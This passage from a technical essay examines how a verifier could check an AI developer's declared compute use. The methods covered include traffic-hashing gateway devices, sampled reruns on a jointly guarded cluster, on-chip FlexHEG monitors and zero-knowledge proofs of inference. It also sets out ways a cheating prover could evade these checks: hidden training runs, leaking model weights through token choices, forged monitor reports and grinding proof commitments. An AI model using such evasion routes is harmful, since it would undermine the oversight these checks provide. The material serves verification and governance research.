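Suppose the developer in the example has bought its 900 servers and serves its chatbot from them. A user's question arrives encrypted. A gateway at the edge of the datacentre removes the encryption and passes the question on to a server. Cankaya and colleagues would put their device just behind the gateway, where questions and answers pass in readable form. The check would then work like this:

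1. The device hashes the traffic in both directions, a fixed number of packets at a time, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The developer stores the original data, together with the settings that produced each answer.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The developer sends the matching records to a separate, guarded cluster, which hashes them to confirm that they are the data that passed through the device.
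5. The cluster runs the declared model on the stored questions and checks that it gives the stored answers. The verifier learns only whether the check succeeded.

A single hash may cover parts of several answers. Suppose the device hashes 150 packets at a time, each packet carries one token, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other. The first hash covers the whole of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The developer has to keep an index of which answers each hash covers, so that it can send both questions to the cluster if the verifier picks the first hash.

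The developer cannot alter a record afterwards, because the hash would change. Nor can it drop a record unnoticed, because the verifier already has the hash and will expect the matching data. But the verifier would not notice a deleted workload certificate unless something else counted the certificates.

Storage would be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues consider a deliberately wasteful case in which 100,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second and send every token in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging. The prover would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 per 28-terabyte disk, that would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a datacentre. On the same assumptions, the developer's 7,200 GPUs would require about 91 petabytes a year, or €1.6 million of disks.

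### What the boundary does not show

If the checks succeed, the answers that left the building came from declared work. Success is also some evidence that the declaration is complete, because a cluster that really generated all those answers had little time for other work. But to draw that conclusion, the verifier must know how many answers the cluster could have generated at full speed. It has the same difficulty when matching power readings to declared work.

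Training is harder to check at the boundary because it can go on for weeks with little outside traffic. The device is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, and Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly prevent the work itself. A developer could secretly train a model on 100 of its servers, but it could not move the weights to another site without creating records it could not explain. It could still use the model inside the building and send out only short results, such as the answer to a research question.

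A verifier could reduce this gap by also tapping the cables between servers. Baker and colleagues treat taps on traffic between chips as a separate layer of verification that owners could add to existing hardware. They say that using this traffic to show that a cluster ran only the declared workload is an open problem.

Verification also depends on the tapped cables being the only way for data to leave the datacentre. Guards would have to search for undeclared cables and transmitters in a building that the prover controls, and Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to others.

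### A device that both sides can watch

The device would sit in the developer's building and handle all its users' conversations. The developer would worry that it might pass text to the verifier, who would worry that the developer had tampered with it. A processor that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but Cankaya and colleagues doubt that anyone can supply one. They cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

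Their design therefore combines parts from both sides and uses passive optical splitters to let each side watch the other's parts. A splitter is a piece of glass, with no processor or software, that divides the light in a fibre into two branches carrying the same signal. An isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, prevents anyone listening on one branch from interfering with the other.

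The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes. A splitter on the processor's output cable gives the developer a copy of them. The developer has the original data, so it can calculate each hash itself and would notice if the processor sent anything else. The processor might still leak information through small delays between hashes. To prevent that, a component that the developer controls receives the hashes and releases them at set times. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this component has not changed them.

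| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | the verifier | the developer recalculates the hashes from its own data |
| Timing control on the hashes | the developer | the verifier compares the hashes before and after |
| Random-number generators | each side relies on its own | each commits to its number before seeing the other's |
| Traffic filter | both | both compare its output with the agreed values |

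The traffic filter deals with hidden channels, which are ways to smuggle information out in traffic that looks innocent. It overwrites the parts of each packet that the sender could otherwise fill freely, and sends packets on at fixed times. Some of the replacement values have to be random for security, and a party that chose them alone could use them to send messages. Both sides therefore pick a number and publish a commitment to it. They then reveal the numbers, and the filter uses a combination:

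shared value = developer's number ⊕ verifier's number

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of the result is 1 where the two numbers differ and 0 where they agree. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to fix its own number before it sees the other side's.

The filter limits hidden channels but does not remove them all. Cankaya and colleagues expect most of the remaining capacity to lie in the model's answers, and the amount depends on how exactly the guarded cluster can reproduce those answers.

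The hashes could also reveal the model's answers. A model typically has a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token and no unpredictable data, the verifier could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and read every answer by looking up the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens together or, better, hashing about 100 packets at a time, which leaves far too many possibilities to try.

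### How many records to check

The guarded cluster can be small because the verifier needs to check only a sample. If a share p of the records is false, one random challenge misses the false ones with probability 1 − p, and k challenges all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001 and k = 3,200, this is 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96%.

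| Share of false records | Challenges for a 96% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 320 |
| 0.1% | 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 32,000 |

The number of challenges needed depends on the share of records that are false, not the total number, so the same 3,200 would be enough for a datacentre with a million records or a trillion. But the verifier must choose which records to challenge after the device has sent the hashes. Otherwise, the developer could behave honestly only where it expected a check. A record that the developer says it has lost must also count against it, because a cheating developer could claim to have lost the false ones.

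Repeating the work would take little compute. If each of the 3,200 records takes 1,000 tokens to reproduce, the total is 3.2 million tokens, which a GPU producing 2,000 tokens a second would finish in about 27 minutes. A large model needs several GPUs just to hold its weights, but one or two servers could probably check a year's sample in an afternoon.

This arithmetic assumes that an honest record always passes. If 1% of honest records failed because the two machines calculate slightly differently, the verifier's 3,200 challenges would produce about 32 false alarms. It would be hard to tell these from the three or so records that were actually false.

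### Why a second run gives a different answer

Computers store most numbers in AI models with a limited number of digits and round after every step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With four digits, 1,000 plus 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

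The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends partly on how many users' requests it is processing together, which changes from moment to moment. Changing the order can slightly change the result. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one is chosen, and every later word then follows from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always took the most likely word.

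Their own method tolerates such differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and takes the highest total. If the developer and the guarded cluster generate the noise from the same starting number, called a seed, the cluster can work out which token it would have chosen at each point. It then calculates a gap:

gap = total for the cluster's own choice − total for the token in the record

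The gap is zero when the two agree. When they disagree because of rounding, the gap is usually small, because the two tokens had nearly equal scores. A different model or different settings produce larger gaps or more of them. The cluster averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a limit taken from runs known to be honest. Because it can process the finished text in one pass instead of generating it again word by word, its throughput is often three to five times higher.

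Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. When the provider secretly cut the model's weights from 16 bits to 4, the method distinguished the two versions almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Less drastic shortcuts, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

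The provider can also save compressed fingerprints of the model's internal numbers as it runs. With these, the cluster needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. But the fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write any text it liked, run the model over it, and submit perfect fingerprints.

The method is weaker when the two sides use different equipment. For the largest of the three models, honest runs on a mixture of GPU types varied so much that the basic version could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the answers, though it could on a closely matched cluster.

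These results are good enough to show that a company is serving the model it claims to serve. They are less reassuring against a prover that deliberately exploits the tolerance by choosing among the tokens that the cluster would accept. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs running at full speed could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Their estimate assumes the worst case, in which the prover controls every answer. But a verifier who wants to stop a secret model from leaving the building still needs more exact reruns.

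### Getting the same bits twice

Software can be written to add numbers in a fixed order whatever else the machine is doing, and two widely used programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes intended to do this. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested how well these modes work. For each model, they made 784 comparisons of the scores it gave in one run and another, varying how the server grouped requests, divided prompts and reused earlier work.

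With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's ordinary mode matched in 282 of the 784 comparisons and its special mode matched in all of them. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, the special mode matched in only 209 or 447, depending on which of two components it used. A verifier that had tested only the Llama model would have wrongly concluded that the special mode reliably produces matches.

Qin and colleagues wrote their own serving program, whose results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also produced a computer-checked proof that its results do not depend on how it schedules the work, though the proof assumes that some components, including the compiler, work correctly. The program was faster than vLLM's special mode but slower than the ordinary modes of both vLLM and SGLang, so a company that runs thousands of GPUs would pay more to make its work easy to check.

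The guarantee also holds only on a fixed platform, so a cluster that repeats the developer's work would need the same type of GPU, and the verifier might have to buy chips from a vendor it distrusts. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this problem. It works out how NVIDIA's GPUs round and order their sums, then reproduces their matrix multiplications on an ordinary CPU. The results matched exactly in every test, on three generations of GPU and three number formats. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a model's arithmetic but not all of it. A CPU is also far slower than a GPU, so the method would suit a few spot checks better than thousands of reruns.

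Exactness matters more in training, because each step builds on the one before. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing companies that adapt models for customers, allows no tolerance, because a cheat could use many small permitted deviations to push a model gradually off course. The repeated step must match the original bit for bit, which the method achieves on matching machines by first restoring the random-number generator and the complete state of the training software. *OPEN-1B* (2026) goes further with a training run designed so that anyone can repeat any step on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary CPUs and get exactly the same result.

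A small cluster can check a large training run one step at a time. If a step takes 10 seconds on 7,200 GPUs, 72 GPUs of the same type could repeat it in about 17 minutes, provided they have enough memory and the software performs additions in the same order. The developer would have to choose such software before training began, because with ordinary software the verifier could reproduce the step only approximately.

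### A small cluster with two sets of guards

This moves the need for trust from the datacentre to the guarded cluster. The cluster receives the developer's weights and some of its users' conversations, and its results determine whether the developer is found to have complied. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

This is still much easier to achieve than a trustworthy datacentre. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure together. In the example, the two sides would guard one room with a few servers instead of a building with 900. The servers in that room run no customers' work, so the guards can switch them off whenever they disagree. The guards also don't need to let repair staff in, since it may be simpler to destroy a broken server and replace it.

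Confidential computing also fits better in such a room. Hardware vendors assume that their chips run in guarded surroundings, and a room that neither side can enter alone comes much closer to this than the suspect's own datacentre. Cankaya and colleagues refer to work on facilities where the prover repeats the chosen computations under attestation, with tight control over what leaves. They also suggest that the cluster could use chips that nobody trusts, if taps controlled all the information flowing in and out. A chip with a hidden function could then reveal little about the developer's secrets, because only a pass or a fail would leave the room.

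If the prover supplied rigged machines along with the recorded answers, the machines could produce a false verdict by copying those answers. With exact reruns, the guards could prevent this by loading only the questions and settings, then comparing the hash of the new answer with the hash held by the verifier. This precaution would not work for the tolerant method, which needs the recorded answer as an input.

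However small the cluster, it would hold a complete copy of the weights close to foreign guards. Two rival governments would also have to agree on a site, the equipment and who holds the keys. A domestic regulator could set up such a cluster more easily, perhaps in the same room where it tests models before release.

### A monitor beside every chip

Other proposals put the monitoring equipment next to the AI chips. In one design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a small extra processor sits between each chip and everything it connects to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that this "guarantee processor" could read all data and instructions going to and from the chip, and would share a tamper-proof enclosure with it. One enclosure could also hold several chips.

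Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (FlexHEG), want the processor that monitors the chip to have an open design, so that both sides can check it for hidden functions. They favour a version in which all of the chip's data pass through the monitor, so the verifier need not trust what happens inside the chip. This version could be built by replacing the network card in each server. Baker and colleagues class FlexHEG with network taps for this reason, but note that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

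| | Secure Gateway Device | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Position | on the cables at the datacentre's boundary | next to each chip or group of chips |
| Number for 7,200 GPUs | one or a few | up to 7,200 |
| Data it can check | traffic in and out | also data that never leave the building |
| What both sides rely on | physical splitters, and each side's own parts | an open processor and its enclosure |
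| When the check happens | afterwards, from stored records | possibly while the work runs |
| Can it stop forbidden work? | no | yes, if its rules require it |

FlexHEG would detect a training run that sends nothing out of the building, which the gateway device cannot do alone. It also reintroduces the risk that the owner will copy a component's keys and forge its reports. An open design and a purpose-built enclosure should make this harder, but the owner would have up to 7,200 units on which to practise the attack.

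The monitors would also take longer to install. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in monitors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace ordinary chips in frontier AI, counting from the day a manufacturer starts work. Adding monitors to existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Petrie and Aarne guess that companies could bear extra costs of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations demanded it, and 20% with strong political backing.

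### Evidence that a private service does not have

So far, the developer has been able to read its users' conversations and therefore to store them. Confidential computing that only stops a cloud company from reading the conversations would not change this, and the developer could still produce them when the verifier asked.

Some services, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's message summaries, are meant to prevent even the company that provides them from seeing users' data. The encrypted connection ends inside the protected environment, and the software keeps no lasting copy of the conversation.

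A tap in front of such a service would record only ciphertext. Cankaya and colleagues allow for encryption inside a datacentre. The device hashes the ciphertext, and the prover stores the plaintext and the session keys (the temporary keys for each connection) so that the guarded cluster can decrypt the traffic later. But the operator of a private service has neither, so when the verifier picks a record, the operator can hand over only ciphertext that matches the hash.

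This conflict is an inference from comparing the two kinds of design, and nobody has demonstrated it by combining them. But it follows from the main purpose of each. Ciphertext looks like random data, so the verifier cannot tell an encrypted answer to a student from an encrypted piece of a secretly trained model. A verifier that accepted records nobody could open would let the developer send out anything by calling it a private conversation, while one that counted them as failures would fail every private service.

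Test questions from the verifier would not solve this problem. The verifier could pose as an ordinary user, keep its own copy of each conversation and have the guarded cluster repeat it. In a private service, the developer would find it hard to recognise these conversations and treat them differently. But the verifier could not use them to check the ciphertext sent to other people, and a developer's accomplice would never volunteer a record for checking.

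### Records that only the guarded cluster can open

One possible answer is to keep the records in a form the operator cannot read. Before the software in the protected environment deletes a conversation, it encrypts the text, the seed and the session key with the guarded cluster's public key, and the operator stores the result. When the verifier picks a hash, the operator sends the matching encrypted record to the cluster, which decrypts it, repeats the computation and reports only a pass or a fail.

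The verifier would not have to trust the chip that wrote the record, because a false record would not match the tap's hashes of the traffic, or rerunning the model would not reproduce it. A chip whose security was broken could therefore expose users' conversations without making the evidence false. Users could also check from an attestation that the software encrypts records only with the cluster's key.

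However, the service could no longer promise that it keeps no records, only that the company cannot read them. A thief could steal these records or a court could demand them, and a single key could open what might be a year of conversations. The two governments could each hold half of the key, so that neither could read the conversations alone. That may be little comfort to someone who talks to a chatbot about an illness, since the governments could still agree to read them together.

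Deleting most records quickly would reduce the danger. The software could hold each conversation in protected memory for an hour while the verifier draws its sample from that hour's hashes, then lock the chosen conversations for the cluster and erase the rest. If the chatbot has 10 million conversations a day of 20 kilobytes each, an hour's worth comes to about 8 gigabytes, which 900 servers could easily hold.

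With 3,200 challenges a day, about one conversation in 3,100 would go to the cluster. A person who used the chatbot once a day would have an 11% chance of at least one conversation being repeated there within a year. If the verifier spread the 3,200 challenges over a year, that chance would fall to about 0.03%. The verifier would still probably catch a developer that falsified 0.1% of its records all year, but it would almost certainly miss one that falsified the same share for a single day.

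Quick deletion also has drawbacks for the verifier. If an informant came forward in March about events in January, only the hashes of the records would remain. A server that crashed would lose its last hour of conversations, so the verifier would have to set a limit on crashes and treat anything above it as a violation.

A monitor beside each chip might avoid storing conversations by checking the work as it happens and releasing only the result. But the monitor would have to read data that confidential computing hides. Petrie and Aarne note that its current version blocks outside devices from reading a GPU's memory directly, and that NVIDIA might have to change this. Users would then have to trust the monitor with every conversation, not just the few in a sample. The verifier would also depend, again, on a device in the prover's building.

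## Can zero-knowledge proofs replace trusted hardware?

A guarded cluster can repeat the developer's work only if the developer hands over its weights. A zero-knowledge proof could let the developer keep the weights private, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer in the example would publish a commitment to its weights, and could then accompany any answer with a proof that the committed model produced it.

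Solberg points out in *Sable* (2026) that anyone can check such a proof later without the weights, and that its guarantee depends only on cryptographic assumptions. The guarantee holds regardless of who designed the chips or has opened them. Even a developer that had copied the signing keys from all 900 of its servers could not prove a false statement.

### Checking a product without repeating it

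Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheap way to check such a product. Suppose the developer multiplies A by B and reports the result, C:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| correct C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| false C | 19, 22 | 43, 51 |

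The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (3, 2), and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr:

Br = (5·3 + 6·2, 7·3 + 8·2) = (27, 37)

A(Br) = (1·27 + 2·37, 3·27 + 4·37) = (101, 229)

Cr = (19·3 + 22·2, 43·3 + 50·2) = (101, 229)

The false C gives (101, 231), so the verifier rejects it. The verifier would miss this error only if the second random number were 0. If it draws each number from 0 to 999, any wrong product has at most a one in a thousand chance of passing. Repeating the check with fresh numbers reduces that to one in a million.

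For matrices this small, the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to redo the work. For matrices with n rows and columns, the check takes 3n² multiplications, while the ordinary method of recomputing takes n³. When n is 10,000, the check takes 300 million multiplications and recomputing takes a trillion.

The verifier must choose r after the developer has fixed C. A developer that knew r in advance could report a second row of 45 and 47, which would pass because 45·3 + 47·2 is also 229.

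### Keeping the matrices secret

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have A and B. In a language model, A would hold numbers computed from the user's question and B would hold weights, so the verifier would learn both.

Newer proof systems keep the matrices behind commitments and reduce the question until it concerns one number from each. The verifier picks another random pair, u = (1, 2), and asks about a single total:

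u·(Cr) = 1·101 + 2·229 = 559

If C is correct, this total equals 7·27 + 10·37, where (7, 10) is uA and (27, 37) is Br. The developer can prove this with a method called sumcheck. It sends a formula that gives the first term when x is 0 and the second when x is 1:

g(x) = (7 + 3x)(27 + 10x) = 189 + 151x + 30x²

The verifier sees only the expanded form on the right. It checks that g(0) + g(1) = 189 + 370 = 559 and picks a random x, say 4. The developer must then show that g(4), which is 1,273, equals 19 × 67. The numbers 19 and 67 are weighted sums of the entries of A and B respectively, and the verifier's random choices set the weights. The developer uses a kind of commitment that lets it prove such a sum without opening the individual entries. Each round halves the number of terms, so a total with 16,384 terms takes 14 rounds.

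The verifier now sees very few numbers, but each reveals a little about the weights. Solberg's system, Sable, stops at this stage, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model. A zero-knowledge layer prevents this by mixing random numbers into the committed tables and the developer's messages. The equations still hold, but the values the verifier sees reveal nothing about the weights.

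For steps in a model that are not multiplications, such as rounding or taking an exponential, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. The two sides don't have to exchange messages, because the developer can derive the "random" choices by hashing everything it has committed to so far.

The verifier still has to trust the software that makes and checks the proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that a reworked version of one system's code accepted a proof even after someone had altered the weights, because the code never tied the weights' values to the claim. Someone therefore has to inspect the software, though a published program is much easier to inspect than a chip.

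These proofs also do not hide the user's question from the developer, which must run the model on it. Homomorphic encryption does hide the question, because it lets a server compute on data it cannot read. But it does not by itself prove what the server computed, since the server could run a different program and return a valid encryption of the wrong answer. Researchers therefore add separate checks. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) does this for models whose weights are public. According to Gloria Z, researchers seem to agree that TEEs are the more practical way to keep users' questions private.

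### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

zkLLM, published in 2024, was the starting point for large models. It took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and another 803 seconds to prove a run. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time of 388 seconds, a proof size of 183 kilobytes and a checking time of 2.4 seconds.

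Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take 18 days. That estimate treats the 803 seconds as the time needed to prove one token. Solberg lists the same 803 seconds as covering 2,048 tokens, so the whole answer would take about 13 minutes. A prover can process the finished text in one pass instead of starting again for every token.

Progress in 2025 was mostly on smaller models or more general tools. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, generates a proof for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes a compiler that converts many kinds of model into provable form, but Karvonen and colleagues put its proving time at about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

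Two systems from late 2026 are far faster. Sable proved a 4,096-token run of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. Per parameter and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a newer GPU and Sable does not hide the weights. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide them, and Solberg reports that it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token.

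| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | – | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | – | – | yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | no |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s for all 24 | 19 MB each | – | yes |

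The systems in the last two rows prove different things. Sable covers every token of a reply, the random choices among likely words, and the point where the reply stops. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the one most likely to follow the text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but a reply that someone has cut short still passes.

The start-up Attestable has published its own proving speeds, but they are harder to assess. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, notes that as of 12 August 2026 outsiders could not rerun the tests and Attestable had not said which proof system it used.

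### The price beside a TEE

In June 2026, Gloria Z wrote that zero-knowledge proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude. The newest systems slow it less. Proving a run of Qwen2.5 with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as performing the run with Sable's own software, and about 90 times as long as performing it on a well-tuned ordinary server. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's time at about 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

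Solberg timed long questions with 16-token answers, and generating text is slower than reading it. But the multiple seems to hold for longer answers on a busy machine. When 32 users shared a GPU and each received 512 tokens, Solberg's software took about 2.4 seconds per user, and a proof of that much text would take roughly 43 times as long.

A TEE is far cheaper than zero-knowledge proofs. In NVIDIA's tests, confidential mode reduced throughput by at most 7.5%, which the developer could make up by adding about 73 servers to its 900. If proving an answer took 50 times as much computation as producing it, the developer would need about 45,000 more servers to prove every answer. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request would cost 6.4 cents, or $640,000 a day for a chatbot with 10 million conversations of that length.

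The developer would also have to serve a slightly different model. A proof needs an exact result, so Sable replaces the usual arithmetic with whole numbers and fixed rules for rounding. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 had a different most likely next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a test text, and it scored 81.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. A regulator would have to run its safety tests on the whole-number version, because the proofs don't cover the original.

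Serving it is also slower. With 32 users, Solberg's software produced 213 tokens a second, against 366 for an ordinary 8-bit version. That is a 42% loss, not counting the work of generating proofs. Better engineering may reduce this. For now, the June survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) seems right to call industry's proof systems early-stage infrastructure and not a drop-in replacement for ordinary serving.

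### Proofs about training

Training is harder to prove than inference. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues introduced ZkAudit in 2024. It lets a developer commit to its training data and weights, prove that training on the data produced the weights, and later prove that its answers to an auditor's questions about either are correct. They demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

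Each training step involves running the model, calculating corrections and updating the weights, and a proof has to cover all of this. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. Liang and colleagues consider this approach impractical for language models with current techniques.

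One proposal is to prove facts about the finished model. The auditor decides how to score the model, the developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the test material. The developer then proves the committed model's score. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, and checking took under half a second. These times come from benchmarks of separate operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

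This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. But the developer sees the questions once the auditor reveals them, so a test inside a TEE is better suited to the regulator's 1,000 secret questions about biological weapons. The proof also shows only how the model behaves on the test, so a developer that had promised not to use certain data, or to stay under a limit on computation, could break its promise and still produce the same proof.

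### Proving only a sample

Proving only some of its answers would cost the developer much less. Suppose a network tap has recorded hashes of all the traffic, and the verifier picks 3,200 answers a day. At Solberg's price, proving them would cost about $205 and take 82 hours of GPU time, which four GPUs could supply. A guarded cluster could recompute the same answers for much less, but unlike the proofs, it would need a copy of the weights and guards from both sides. For a secret model, the developer would have to use a proof system that hides the weights, since Sable would reveal them within a week at this rate. The developer would also have to serve all its users with the whole-number version of the model, because it could not know in advance which answers the verifier would pick.

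Song goes further and samples within each answer. The developer runs its ordinary software, commits to the intermediate results, and proves only randomly chosen blocks of the calculation, with an allowance for rounding. The number of blocks depends on how much cheating the verifier will tolerate. As with random checks of stored records, k samples all miss a bad share σ of the work with probability (1 − σ)^k. In Song's public version, the samples come from a hash of the developer's own commitment, so a cheat could keep making new commitments until the samples missed the bad work. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and requires the overall chance of success to stay below 2^−40. Each group of samples must therefore miss with a probability below 2^−104, which takes 105 samples when σ is one half. The three groups together need 315 samples.

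At that setting, a developer could skip almost half the work on every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the proving work. If a regulator drew the samples itself after a single commitment, 44 would be enough to catch a 10% fraud 99% of the time.

Song's trials do not yet show a saving in computing time. A model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, longer than Sable needs for a complete proof of a model more than 50 times larger, although Song's design aims to hide much more. Song's guarantee also does not cover some deliberate tricks. In one, the developer blanks out most of the model's processing of a long prompt. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt, while only about 4% of the work would count as bad. Song considers the trick too exotic for a company trying to save money,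 but a regulator may face a developer with other motives.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reduces the computation needed for checking even further by following a single path of connected values through the network. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking took 12 milliseconds. However, the guarantee is weaker and depends on assumptions about how models behave instead of on cryptography. The proof also has to include the weights along the path.

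A developer could also prove only the step that matters most. For a safety filter, this might be the classifier's verdict on a prompt, which can be easier to prove because classifiers can be much smaller than the models they protect. The rest of the service would run in a TEE at nearly full speed. Someone who broke into the chip could forge its attestations but not the classifier's verdict. The verifier would still depend on the TEE for evidence that the main model answered the same prompt the classifier checked.

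### Statements that a proof cannot cover

Zero-knowledge proofs cover only the computations that the developer submits, however efficient the proofs become. Song says the claim being proved is about possessing a valid record of the calculation, "not about which GPU executed what". The developer could prove that every chatbot answer was computed correctly while training an undeclared model in the next rack. To check that nothing was left out, a verifier still needs meters, taps or inspections.

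A proof also needs a statement precise enough to write as equations. "The model with this commitment gave real help on fewer than 20 of these 1,000 questions" qualifies if a fixed program does the marking. "This model is safe" does not, because nobody knows how to define safety as a calculation. Liang and colleagues let the auditor choose both the scoring rule and the test material, so their proof can guarantee the score but not that the test measures the right danger.
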